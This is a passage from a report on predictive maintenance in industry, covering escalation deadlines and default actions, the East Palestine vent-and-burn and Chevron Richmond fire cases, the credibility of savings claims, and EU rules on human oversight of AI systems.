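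The time limits must apply at night and on weekends because the bearing keeps running then. A manager who answers only during office hours can be unreachable from 6 pm on Friday to 8 am on Monday, which is 62 hours, or almost four times the full 16 hours. Each role needs an on-call deputy with the same authority.

### Choosing the default action

If the last time limit expires without a decision, the plant still has to do something with the compressor. Engineers can choose the default beforehand by adding the danger of stopping to the break-even rule for alarm thresholds. For the next day of operation, stopping is better than continuing when

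p × L > S + r × H

Here *p* is the chance that the compressor fails that day and *L* is the loss if it does. *S* is the value of the output lost by stopping, *r* is the chance that shutting down or restarting causes an accident, and *H* is the harm from that accident.

Suppose a failure costs $20 million, a stop costs $400,000 in lost output, and one stop in 1,000 causes a $50 million accident. The accident risk adds an average of $50,000 to each stop, for a total of $450,000. Stopping is then better than continuing if the chance of failure is above 2.25%.

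Most plants have a third option. Suppose a lower load cuts the chance of failure by 70%, costs $100,000 in output, and carries a tenth of the accident risk of a full stop. The expected costs are:

| Chance of failure in the next day | Continue | Reduce load | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100,000 | $135,000 | $450,000 |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $405,000 | $450,000 |
| 10% | $2,000,000 | $705,000 | $450,000 |

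Continuing is cheapest below 0.75%, reducing load is cheapest from there up to 5.75%, and stopping is cheapest above that. The default should therefore change as the fault grows. The operator might reduce load when the first deadline passes and stop the compressor if there is still no decision a day later.

These figures are invented, but the ranges are wide enough that nobody needs a precise forecast. An engineer who can't tell whether the chance of failure is 2% or 4% can still see that reducing load is the right default.

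A default also changes how people behave before the deadline. Whether the default is to keep running or to stop, anyone who prefers that outcome can get it by not answering. The log should therefore record the default as the decision of whoever let the time limit expire.

### Objections to escalation and defaults

Production managers may reasonably fear needless shutdowns. Suppose five matters a year reach the end of the escalation chain undecided, each with an estimated 5% chance of failure, and the operator reduces load each time. This costs $525,000 a year on average and avoids $3.5 million in expected losses from failures. If the software overestimates the risk and the real chance is 0.5%, the plant loses a net $175,000 a year. That loss is acceptable as protection in case the 5% estimate is right, but a plant that applies its default every week should find out why its escalations go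 unanswered.

Shutdown and restart can also be dangerous, as the Toledo refinery's late emergency shutdown showed. If one stop in 50 caused the $50 million accident, a stop would cost $1.4 million on average, and reducing load would be the better default even at a 10% chance of failure. Engineers therefore need a separate estimate for each operating state. A default that takes effect early enough for a slow, planned shutdown is also safer than one that leaves only an emergency shutdown.

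A harder problem is that people may pass every difficult choice upward, because escalating is safer for them than deciding. The queue formula for alerts also applies to the person at the top. If a plant manager can settle four such matters a day and receives two, each takes half a day on average from arrival to decision. If she receives three and a half, each takes two days, which is three times as long as the compressor has. She may then approve whatever she is given without proper review, which in effect leaves the decisions to the people who escalated them to avoid deciding.

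A plant can discourage unnecessary escalation by requiring anyone who escalates to include a recommendation and say what stops them from deciding. "This needs more money than I can approve" is a good reason. If the reason is a missing measurement, a technician can supply it faster than the plant manager can. The manager should also be able to return a decision to its owner with a promise of support if it turns out badly, since the owner probably escalated it for fear of blame.

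### Thirteen minutes in East Palestine

Having a clear decision owner helps little if the information doesn't reach that person. Three days after the East Palestine derailment that followed the missed bearing alert, officials had to decide what to do with five tank cars of vinyl chloride, a toxic, flammable chemical. No AI was involved in the decision.

The fear was that the chemical had begun to polymerise, its molecules linking into chains and releasing heat. In a closed tank, that heat can speed up the reaction until the tank explodes. Norfolk Southern's contractors recommended a "vent and burn", which meant blowing holes in the cars with explosives and burning the contents in the open.

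The decision belonged to the incident commander, the local fire chief. The NTSB found that he had 13 minutes to make it. He agreed to the burn, which sent flames and black smoke over the town.

Experts at OxyVinyls, which made the chemical and knew it best, didn't believe a runaway reaction was happening, but their view never reached the commander. The tank cars had also been cooling, whereas a runaway reaction would have heated them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024), NTSB investigators said the railroad and its contractors kept insisting on a vent and burn when this evidence should have made them reconsider. The investigators also said the railroad and its contractors had withheld accurate information about the tanks from OxyVinyls.

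Norfolk Southern defends the decision. It says it considered factors besides temperature, including how the tanks' pressure relief devices had malfunctioned, and that nothing kept OxyVinyls from joining the discussion in the command centre. Ohio's governor and the first responders say the information they had that day suggested an explosion was probably imminent. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told Congress that the burn wasn't necessary.

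The commander's choice was defensible given what he knew. If an explosion would do ten times as much harm as a planned burn, burning is right when the chance of an explosion is above 10%, and he had heard that one was likely. If OxyVinyls was right, the chance was close to zero. The decision depended on this probability, which he had no independent way to check, so his formal authority amounted to little more than approving the contractors' recommendation.

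Whether he should have delayed to ask someone else depends on how dangerous it was to wait. On the same assumption, if an hour's delay carried a 1% chance of an explosion, using that hour to consult the chemical's maker was worthwhile as long as doing so had more than about a 9% chance of showing that the burn was unnecessary. If the chance of an explosion was 5%, the consultation needed more than about a 47% chance of showing this. A commander facing such a deadline should therefore ask what will happen when it passes and what measurement supports that prediction. Falling temperatures were a reason to doubt that a few more minutes would have been fatal.

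Norfolk Southern's point about the command centre shows why people who disagree need a way to be heard that doesn't depend on their finding the right room. An incident commander is busy and may not know that a chemical company's experts are available. Someone on the commander's staff should be responsible for asking the manufacturer directly, without going through the railroad's contractors, and for reporting any disagreement before an irreversible step.

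The NTSB recommended new guidance on when to use a vent and burn. In its settlement with the federal government, Norfolk Southern agreed to lead an industry-wide review of how to make such decisions.

### What other escalation rules provide

Alarm management, incident command and railway control each solve a different part of the problem:

| | Process alarm | Incident command | Scottish rail control before Carmont |
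|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A reading passes a set limit | Someone reports an emergency | Someone reports an obstruction |
| First owner | Control-room operator | One incident commander | Unclear outside the listed high-risk sites |
| Time limit | Engineers can work it out beforehand | The commander, or whoever advises the commander, sets it | None for slowing a train |
| If nobody acts | A safety function may trip | The hazard takes its course | Trains run at normal speed |

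Alarm management is the most precise because engineers can study each alarm before anything goes wrong. The international standard defines an alarm as a signal "requiring a timely response" (quoted in Institution of Chemical Engineers [IChemE], 2021). The International Electrotechnical Commission's edition (IEC, 2022) has a clause on the response time each alarm allows, and it distinguishes alarms that an operator has acknowledged from those that nobody has.

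That distinction is useful for escalation, but an acknowledgement shows only that someone has seen the alarm. An operator at Toledo, with 52 alarms every ten minutes, could have acknowledged many of them without dealing with any. A plant should therefore keep the escalation timer running until the action has taken effect.

Incident command works better in situations nobody has planned for, because one person can take charge of people from many organisations. Its weakness is that this person needs time to learn what is going on. In East Palestine, firefighters took about an hour to find out what the train was carrying, and didn't order an evacuation until about two hours after the derailment. A federal rule completed in June 2024 requires railroads to tell first responders immediately what a train is carrying.

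At Carmont, gold command also had the disadvantage of relying on an overloaded manager to call it. A plant could call in extra help automatically, for example when three escalations are open at once. The people on call might sometimes come in unnecessarily, but this costs far less than a needless shutdown.

### Who receives the cases an AI can't decide

Some AI systems pass a case to a person when they are too uncertain to decide it. Gaube and colleagues call this handover and consider it the least demanding form of effective oversight, because the person doesn't have to catch mistakes the AI missed. But the person still has to know enough about the situation to take over safely. An engineer who last looked at the compressor a month ago may need most of her four hours to catch up.

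A design that sends uncertain cases "to a human" leaves nobody clearly responsible, just as an email to five engineers does. The right recipient depends on what the uncertainty is about. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who watch the system over weeks and redesign or retrain it. By the same logic, one doubtful compressor reading should go to the reliability engineer on call. If the software suddenly flags every compressor on the site as uncertain, the people who maintain the model need to know too, because the engineer can't fix the problem case by case.

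Someone also needs time to handle the escalated cases. Suppose the software handles 400 alerts a day and escalates 5% of them, and each escalated case takes 20 minutes. Those 20 cases take nearly seven hours, which fills one engineer's day. If the plant starts processing a different gas and the share rises to 15%, the cases take 20 hours. The software is likely to escalate the most cases when conditions are unusual, which is when staff are busiest with other work. It will also escalate the hardest cases, so 20 minutes may be too low an estimate.

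A plant with too few people to decide every case would do better to calculate how many it needs on a bad day and set a safe default, such as a lower load, for the cases nobody reaches. Letting the software decide more cases itself only hides the shortage.

The software's delays also count against the time limit. Chen and colleagues note that how fast a digital twin must compute depends on the pace of the physical system it controls. The pace of that system should also determine how quickly the software hands over a decision. If the software spends ten of the compressor's 16 hours collecting more data before it reports that it can't decide, the remaining six are enough for only one role. A limit on how long the software may take before handing over the case would prevent this, and it should send the evidence, the deadline and the default action with the case.

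AI agents could also run the escalation itself. An agent can track the time, phone the next person on the list and keep calling until somebody accepts, without having to judge the state of the bearing. The plant would still need a simple timer outside the agent to warn the control room if the agent stops working, because staff could otherwise assume from its silence that someone had taken the decision.

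## How recommendations shape spending on repair and replacement

A plant can decide on a repair early enough and still lack the money, parts or shutdown days to carry it out. Companies usually allocate these months or years ahead, so predicted repairs often have to compete for a place in the budget long before they become urgent.

### Ranking work and postponing it

A plant with more repairs waiting than it can afford has to rank them. One reasonable method is to estimate the loss each job would avoid and divide it by the job's cost. The table shows three invented jobs, assuming that each would remove the risk of failure for a year:

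| Job | Cost | Chance of failure this year | Loss from a failure | Loss avoided per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a pump bearing | $50,000 | 30% | $400,000 | $2.40 |
| Replace a compressor bearing | $200,000 | 5% | $20 million | $5.00 |
| Inspect a pipe and replace thin sections | $500,000 | Unknown | $200 million | $4.00 if the chance is 1%, $0.40 if it is 0.1% |

A manager who ranks a pump, a compressor and a pipe only by their chance of failure will choose the pump, but a dollar spent on the compressor avoids about twice as much loss as a dollar spent on the pump. The pipe has no sensors or recent measurements, so nobody knows the chance of failure needed to rank it. If the manager enters zero because there has been no warning, the pipe goes to the bottom of the list.

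Predictions also influence how long a plant postpones an overhaul. If an overhaul costs $10 million and the company pays 7% a year for capital, waiting a year saves $700,000. The delay is worthwhile if it adds less than 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a $50 million failure. A good forecast can distinguish a compressor for which delay would add half a point from one for which it would add five. But budgets show only the current year's saving, not the added risk.

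### Monitoring or replacement

Suppose a machine has a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs $50 million, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. Replacing the machine would remove the risk and cost $0.7 million a year. Monitoring it would cost $0.2 million a year and detect 80% of failures in time to prevent them. If staff act on a share *a* of those warnings, the yearly cost of monitoring, in millions of dollars, is

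0.2 + (1 − 0.8 × a) × 1 = 1.2 − 0.8 × a

| Choice | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1.0 million |
| Replace the machine | $0.7 million |
| Monitor, and act on every warning | $0.4 million |
| Monitor, and act on half the warnings | $0.8 million |

Monitoring is cheaper than replacement only if staff act on more than 62.5% of the warnings. If they act on less than 25%, monitoring is worse than doing nothing, because the plant pays for warnings it hardly uses.

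Better software can't make up for staff failing to act on warnings. If they act on only half, the total cost would be $0.7 million a year, the same as replacement, even if the software detected every failure. An additional sensor that raises detection from 80% to 90% saves $100,000 a year if staff act on every warning but only $50,000 if they act on half, so at a price of $60,000 a year it is worth buying in the first case but not the second.

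The example leaves out the cost of responding to warnings. If each real warning leads to a $5 million planned repair, and one false warning a year costs $50,000 to check, the break-even share rises from 62.5% to about 75%. But replacement doesn't always remove the whole risk. If the new machine still had a 0.2% yearly chance of the same failure, the original break-even share would fall to 50%.

The case for investing in monitoring therefore depends on who must respond to the warnings. A supplier can quote a detection rate, but the share of warnings acted on in time depends on the plant's own staff, spare parts and shutdown schedule. A request for monitoring funds should name the person responsible for the warnings and estimate that share. A plant where urgent repairs already wait for months cannot reasonably assume that it will act on every warning in time.

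### Ten years of recommendations at Richmond

On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the escaping oil caught fire. Chevron staff had been recommending closer inspection or replacement of the pipe for ten years, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). Engineers, not AI, made these recommendations, but prediction software that relied on the refinery's recorded measurements would probably have made the same mistake as the people who declined them.

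The pipe carried light gas oil at about 640°F. At such temperatures, sulphur compounds in the oil react with the iron in steel and gradually thin the pipe wall. This can happen up to 16 times faster in carbon steel that contains very little silicon. The 52-inch section that burst contained 0.01% silicon, while the elbow next to it contained 0.16% and had thinned much less. The refinery had traditionally measured wall thickness at elbows and other fittings with more silicon, so its records understated how much the pipe had thinned.

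A refinery replaces pipes like this one during a turnaround, a planned shutdown for major maintenance. This unit had turnarounds in 2007 and 2011, and Chevron planned the next for 2016.

| When | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An inspector finds corrosion in the section that later burst and recommends replacing the pipe in 2007 | The planning team replaces only the part beyond the pumps |
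| 2006 | Five specialists recommend monitoring the pipe with sensor bracelets | The unit's manager agrees, but the bracelets cover only a small part of the pipe, not including that section |
| 2009 | Chevron's corporate metallurgists recommend inspecting every component of such pipes | The refinery's reliability department considers this unfunded work and requests a new pipe instead |
| 2010–2011 | The refinery's materials group and a separate review before the turnaround recommend a more resistant steel | The planning team declines |
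| March 2012 | A corporate reliability expert finds that the refinery is not following the 2009 advice | He tells the inspection staff, but not the managers who control the money |

The planning team had six members from operations, inspection, maintenance, engineering and capital projects. They followed written criteria intended to limit a turnaround to necessary work. In 2007, a job could qualify if the equipment would otherwise need attention within ten years, but in 2011 the period was five years. The recorded measurements suggested that the pipe would last until 2016, so the request did not qualify and never reached the refinery managers, who ranked only qualifying jobs.

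The records were incomplete partly because of another rule. The inspector's 2002 finding went into the notes instead of the database because it came from a spot that was not an official measuring point. Nobody inspected that section again. The bracelets produced unreliable data, and the refinery did not follow up with a full manual inspection.

The safety board's most important criticism is that the planning process rejected requests that lacked hard data, even when the work was meant to collect that data. When engineers asked to inspect every component in another unit, the team replied that they could do it while the unit was running. But the refinery's inspection database classed any pipe above 450°F as too hot to measure safely during operation.

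The refinery had two more chances to act on the 8-inch pipe during the 2011 turnaround. A 12-inch pipe carrying the same oil was so thin that Chevron had to replace much of it immediately, but the team did not take this as a warning about the 8-inch pipe. Measurements also suggested that the 8-inch pipe would fall below its alert thickness of 0.14 inches before 2016. An engineer had calculated a minimum of 0.036 inches for a short piece near a pump, and the inspector mistakenly thought this applied to the whole line. The refinery then lowered the alert level to 0.10 inches, and under the new level the pipe no longer needed attention.

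Staff could have appealed to the unit's manager, but none did, and the board could not say whether an appeal would have succeeded. Dozens of people knew about the recommendation, but nobody with a budget was responsible for it. The metallurgists and inspectors had little experience of arguing for money, and no senior manager was responsible for carrying out the corporate experts' advice.

### The afternoon of the leak

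An operator found a puddle under the pipe at about 3:50 pm. The pipe was dripping about 40 times a minute and could not be isolated from the rest of the unit. He and his supervisors judged the leak serious but not bad enough for a shutdown.

Inspectors then told the group that recent measurements showed the pipe was thick enough to last until 2016. People therefore suspected local damage, such as rubbing against a support, and considered fitting a clamp. A clamp would have been useless because the pipe was thin along its length. Requests for a new pipe had been rejected because of the same incomplete data, which now made it seem reasonable to keep running.

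At about 5 pm, the shift team leader ordered a reduction in the flow. Firefighters tried to pull off the insulation with a long pole to find the leak, but the pipe moved, so contractors built a scaffold. Some of the firefighters thought the oil inside was at about 130°F. When two of them removed the metal covering, vapour appeared and the oil-soaked insulation caught fire. The crew put out the fire and used hoses to knock off more insulation until oil sprayed from the pipe. Managers decided only then to shut down, which takes hours. Some workers had already suggested shutting down, but nobody formally used stop-work authority.

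A vapour cloud soon engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen got out just before it ignited at 6:33 pm, and the last, a firefighter in a fire engine, escaped through the flames in his protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries. Officials told residents of three communities to stay indoors for more than four hours. About 15,000 people sought medical treatment in the following weeks, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

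### What the fire cost and who paid

In *Cost–Benefit Analysis of Proposed California Oil and Gas Refinery Regulations*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Gonzales, Gulden and colleagues (2016) estimated that the fire at Chevron's refinery cost California's economy $1.72 billion, mainly because the refinery produced less fuel. Chevron lost at least $63 million in profit, paid about $10 million in compensation and $1.4 million in fines, and at one point estimated its repair costs at $5.3 million. Its total cost was probably higher than the sum of these figures, about $80 million, because Chevron would not share its final repair costs and had to buy more expensive supplies while the unit was down.

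The planning team had some reason for caution. After the fire, Chevron inspected all 4,600 components in the unit that were susceptible to this corrosion and found only four that were corroding faster than their neighbours. Suppose each of the four had a one-in-ten chance of causing a similar fire. Finding them would then save Chevron about $32 million, or $7,000 per component inspected, and save California about $690 million, or $150,000 per component. At $20,000 per component, inspection would therefore lose money for Chevron but save California far more than it cost, and nobody on the planning team was responsible for counting the state's losses.

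A planning team also needs a way to refuse work, because a turnaround that included everything engineers wanted would be long and expensive. But this team treated a lack of measurements as evidence that the pipe was sound. The corporate metallurgists had already put this pipe in the highest risk category, so the refinery could have started with that category without inspecting every pipe at once.

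### Who measures the savings

Companies justify spending on predictive maintenance with the savings they expect, and often cite savings that other companies report. Equinor puts the value of its industrial AI at $130 million in 2025 and more than $330 million since 2020. Predictive maintenance accounts for $120 million of the total since 2020, or a little over a third, and the rest comes from uses such as planning wells and interpreting seismic data. The company does not give predictive maintenance's share for 2025.

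These figures come from Equinor and cover "value creation and savings" for the company and its partners. Rigzone's *Equinor Says AI Saved It $130MM in 2025* (2026) reported the $130 million as cost cuts, but value creation can include extra production. Equinor's announcement gives no baseline, method or programme cost, and mentions no outside check.

The maintenance figure is plausible. Spread over about six years and 700 machines, it comes to roughly $29,000 per machine a year, and ten avoided breakdowns a year at $2 million each would account for all of it. But companies can easily overcount avoided breakdowns. Suppose a company repairs 50 machines after alerts and credits the software with $2 million for each, or $100 million. If only 10 of them would have failed, the saving is $20 million. If technicians would have caught half of those on their normal rounds, the saving falls to $10 million,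 before subtracting the cost of the software and of 40 needless repairs.

Some claims also include future returns. iTnews' *Woodside Energy reveals financial ROI for its AI-optimised maintenance* puts the Australian energy company's return in the tens of millions "over asset lifecycle". A gas plant can run for decades, so unless the equipment is near the end of its life, much of that return is a forecast.

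To judge a savings claim, readers need to know what the company compared its results with, who did the comparison, and whether the figure includes the cost of sensors, staff and unnecessary repairs. They also need to know how many warnings staff acted on, since a plant whose staff respond less often can't expect the same savings.

### What auditors found in the US military

The US military spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapon systems, and its policy since 2002 has been to use predictive maintenance. It has tried this on ships, trucks, helicopters and other aircraft. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit for Congress by the independent Government Accountability Office, found limited progress in the first 20 years. It also found many reported successes, but little way to confirm them.

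The Army reported that predictive maintenance on Black Hawk helicopters avoided $215 million in costs over six years and freed 5,324 hours of maintenance work. For Chinook helicopters, it reported $24 million and 6,237 hours. That is about $40,000 per hour freed for the Black Hawk and $3,800 for the Chinook, so most of the savings must come from something other than labour, such as parts or avoided accidents. Army officials told auditors they were confident of the benefits but lacked the measures and historical data to show that predictive maintenance had caused them.

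The Navy reported that incidents in which pilots of F/A-18s and similar aircraft suffered from pressure changes or lack of oxygen fell by about 80% after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019. The tool may have worked, but incidents had risen from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017, and people usually try several remedies when a problem grows that much. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

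The GAO also collected claims from private industry, including trucking sources that put the saving at $2,000 to $12,500 per truck a year. Harris and Yellen's truck-fleet study estimated $240. The fleets and methods differ, so the gap doesn't prove the industry figures wrong. Harris and Yellen compared the tool with technicians who already had sensor readings and fault codes, and a comparison with trucks without monitoring would naturally show a larger saving.

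Even a real saving may not reduce spending. An Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by adjusting its routine servicing, for instance by changing oil less often. Military staffing rules tie the number of maintenance workers to the hours of work, so the company could have lost staff. The Army exempted it from cuts and let its mechanics work on other repairs. This was sensible, because a unit that expects to lose staff has a good reason not to report savings, but it meant that the saved hours went to more maintenance and did not reduce spending.

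Spare-parts rules also caused a problem, because a unit normally has to hand in a broken part to get a new one, while predictions are meant to let staff replace parts before they break. The Air Force and Navy had to arrange exceptions for their trials. On the KC-135 refuelling aircraft, the Air Force chose components that seemed to be in good supply, but after three years there were no replacements left. If a budget covers predictions but not the parts needed to act on them, staff will be able to act on a smaller share of warnings.

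That share can also rise. In the Navy's first trial aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. After the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, it responded better in a second trial on the same ship. In the monitor-or-replace example, raising the share from 50% to 70% would cut the yearly cost of monitoring from $0.8 million to $0.64 million, making it cheaper than replacement.

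By January 2026, the military had carried out nine of the GAO's 16 recommendations. All four services had put someone in charge of predictive maintenance, but six of the seven open recommendations concerned measuring or monitoring its results. The Navy had made the most progress, with yearly reporting and measures such as maintenance hours per flight hour.

It is hard to choose a good measure of maintenance. The Navy, for example, once aimed to reduce unplanned repairs to 20% of all maintenance on the F/A-18. Suppose a squadron does 100 jobs, of which 40 are unplanned. If it adds 100 predictive jobs that prevent nothing, the unplanned share falls from 40% to 20%. The squadron meets the target by doing twice as many jobs, but has just as many breakdowns. Breakdowns per flight hour would be harder to reduce by accident.

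### Equipment that produces no warnings

A machine without sensors never appears on a list of alerts. If managers fund the machines with the most warnings, monitored equipment gets repairs and evidence to support the next budget request for it, while an old pipe without sensors goes unrepaired and has no alert data to justify funding.

Military trials also tended to start where data and money already existed. The Navy chose one class of destroyers because its records were more reliable, then a particular ship because it was already due for an overhaul. The Marine Corps picked a new vehicle with built-in diagnostics, partly because funding was available. These are good places to test software, but the results may not carry over to older equipment, and the next round of funding may go to the same places.

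Adding sensors helps only if someone puts them where the danger is. In 2011, the Richmond refinery added 12 measuring points on straight sections of the pipe, but none was on the section that burst. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board instead recommended that a team from several disciplines regularly review how each part of a process could deteriorate, using industry experience and the advice of company experts. Such a review can identify a dangerous pipe before anyone has measured it.

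The board also advised giving one person or group in each refinery the authority to carry out new safety programmes, and tracking the programmes' progress. Chevron managers already reviewed a dashboard of 26 safety measures every week, and those measures affected their performance ratings, but the dashboard did not include the corporate experts' recommendations. If it had, the people who controlled the money would have seen when an inspection was overdue, without a metallurgist having to persuade them.

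In some cases, it is better to reduce the need for monitoring. Steel with at least 9% chromium resists this type of corrosion, and its corrosion rate doesn't vary with silicon content in the same way, so a few measuring points are enough. The board preferred this steel to inspecting every component, because inspection depends on people finding the thin section each time.

A plant could also reserve part of each shutdown budget for equipment with poor data. Planners would judge these jobs by what an inspection might prevent rather than by what they can prove from existing measurements. In the first table, the $500,000 job on the pipe is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.25% chance of preventing the $200 million failure. Engineers could abuse the fund by claiming uncertainty about everything, so it should have a fixed size and its own ranking of jobs.

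### Disasters that don't happen

Small savings are easy to count because they happen often. Suppose one programme saves $50,000 a year on each of 20 pumps, or $1 million in total, and another halves a 2% yearly chance of a $200 million disaster. The second saves twice as much on average, $2 million a year. But over ten years, the chance of having no disaster is 90% with the second programme and 82% without it. A manager who cancels it will probably never see any harm and can report its cost as a saving.

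Break-even analysis is a way to value such a programme without knowing how many disasters it will prevent. Gonzales and colleagues used it to assess stricter safety rules for California's refineries, which they expected to cost refiners $58 million a year. Three very costly accidents, including the Richmond fire, had cost the state's economy an average of about $800 million a year over 16 years. The rules would therefore pay for themselves if they reduced such accidents by 58 / 800, or about 7.3%. People who disagree about how much the rules would help may still agree on whether they would reduce accidents by at least that much.

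The break-even figure depends heavily on a few rare events. More than half of the loss came from one accident, a 2015 explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance. Without it, the break-even rises to about 16%. The cost of the rules was also uncertain, and RAND's range of $20 million to $183 million a year gives a break-even between about 2.5% and 23%.

The choice of whose losses to include matters even more. The researchers estimated that these accidents cost the refiner at least $220 million on average. Three in 16 years come to about $41 million a year, less than the $58 million cost of the rules. On that minimum estimate, refiners would lose money even if the rules prevented every such accident, although the rules would be well worth the cost for the state. An investment case can therefore be correct for the company and still lead to too little protection.

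Near misses can provide some evidence sooner. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours, and a senior commander said the warning may have saved two lives. A savings report might record this only as an early gearbox replacement. A plant should examine the removed part and estimate how close it was to failing and what the failure would have caused. It should report the result separately from routine savings so that one dramatic case doesn't inflate the average.

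The plant can also measure how often staff act on serious warnings in time. If an investment case assumed 80% and the recorded rate is 50%, the managers who approved the money can revisit the choice between monitoring and replacement that year, without waiting for a failure.

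## What regulators and standards require

A plant can set most of its own rules on alarms, overrides and deferrals, within limits set by laws and standards. As of December 2026, hardly any of these laws and standards are both binding on plants and specific to AI. Norway's petroleum regulations are in force but apply to any technology. The EU's AI Act covers AI specifically, but its main duties for industrial systems don't start until 2027 and 2028.

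| Rules | Status in December 2026 | On authority and override |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but not yet applicable | People with competence, training and authority must be able to override high-risk systems |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Makers must ensure that people can stop and correct the machine |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Voluntary, unless a law, regulator or contract requires them | Companies must name who is responsible and control bypasses |
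| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | Voluntary | Humans remain responsible, but it names no role |
| Norwegian petroleum regulations | Binding | Users must be able to monitor and control safety-related systems at all times |

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

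- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the system seems to pose a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and report the problem. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers before introducing the system at their workplace.

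The most important requirement here is Article 26's "authority", which an operator arguably lacks if she needs a manager's permission to disregard the software. But the Act leaves companies free to organise their own staff, so the overseer of a compressor could be the operator, the reliability engineer or an analyst in another country. The Act also sets no limit on how many machines one person may oversee, and no rule for what happens if she doesn't respond. Six months of logs may also be too few, since the fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery came ten years after the first recommendation to replace the pipe.

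A company can't avoid the duties for high-risk AI systems by having a person approve every recommendation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for these systems, and that having such oversight doesn't change how a system is classified.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates don't depend on the standards, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

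Systems already in use by those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier can keep selling identical copies afterwards. A plant that installs maintenance software in 2027 might therefore run it for many years without either article applying.

Companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and this is the duty most likely to affect an ordinary maintenance tool today. Since July, the Act has stated explicitly that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

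### Maintenance tools in critical infrastructure

A maintenance tool in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it meets three conditions, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Its provider must intend it as a safety component. It must help to run road traffic, essential digital systems such as cloud computing centres, or a utility that supplies electricity, gas, heat or water. And the company using it must be a government-designated critical entity, so the same software could be high-risk at one gas company but not at another. The second condition does not cover oil refineries, mines or factories, regardless of how dangerous they are.

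A safety component in this setting is something that directly protects the infrastructure or people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the difference with examples, including these:

| System | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
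| Detection of anomalies in a power grid, to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working without it |
| Predictive maintenance for roads | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Warnings of power cuts to a grid control centre | No | It only gives the operator more information |

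Most predictive maintenance in critical infrastructure therefore looks likely to fall outside Articles 14 and 26. The reasoning is sound as long as the other safeguards are sufficient. The European Commission correctly adds that a false power-cut warning would not cause a power cut, but its argument leaves out missed warnings, which are dangerous if the control centre has come to rely on the tool.

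Reliance on a monitoring tool can grow without any change to its software. Markussen and colleagues warned that a company might cite continuous monitoring as a reason to test its equipment less often. The tool could then become the main precaution instead of one among several.

A company can check whether its maintenance software is essential to safety, however the supplier describes it, by taking it out of the risk calculation. With the trip from the earlier bypass example, an accident happens once in 2,000 years as long as nobody bypasses the trip. If the company's target is once in 10,000 years, something else has to prevent four out of five of those accidents. If the company is counting on the software and the engineer who reads it to do that, the plant misses its target without them, so the software is essential to safety.

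A supplier classifies its tool by the purpose it intended, so it may not know that a customer is using the tool for a high-risk one. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by treating some users as providers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists ways this can happen, including using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or building an agent for one. A designated gas company that replaced pipeline inspections with a chatbot's judgment might therefore take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

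The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, written before the July amendment changed the definition of a safety component, so their examples may change.

### Maintenance tools in machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for new machines. It applies from 20 January 2027. Many older documents give 14 January, but IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, lists the official correction to that date.

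Most of the duties fall on manufacturers. If a machine's behaviour partly evolves by itself, the manufacturer must keep it within a defined task and space, enable it to record safety-related decisions, and make sure that people can correct it at any time. Software alone can be a safety component. An independent body must assess a safety component before sale if it uses machine learning, evolves by itself and performs a safety function. It is unclear whether that includes a model that stops learning before sale.

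The AI Act has its own definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI in a machine is high-risk. A system meets the definition if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. The draft guidelines count detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting that maintenance could cause harm. Their example is AI that detects wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone, which could well describe software that monitors a compressor's bearings.

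Applied to a compressor, the definition might work out as follows:

| Software | Safety component? |
|---|---|
| Predicts bearing failures, and its supplier sells it as protection for people nearby | Yes, because of its purpose |
| Adjusts the load to save energy, but a wrong setting could make the compressor break apart | Yes, because of what its failure could do |
| Predicts bearing wear to reduce downtime | Depends on whether a missed fault would endanger anyone |
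| Finds the cheapest spare parts | No |

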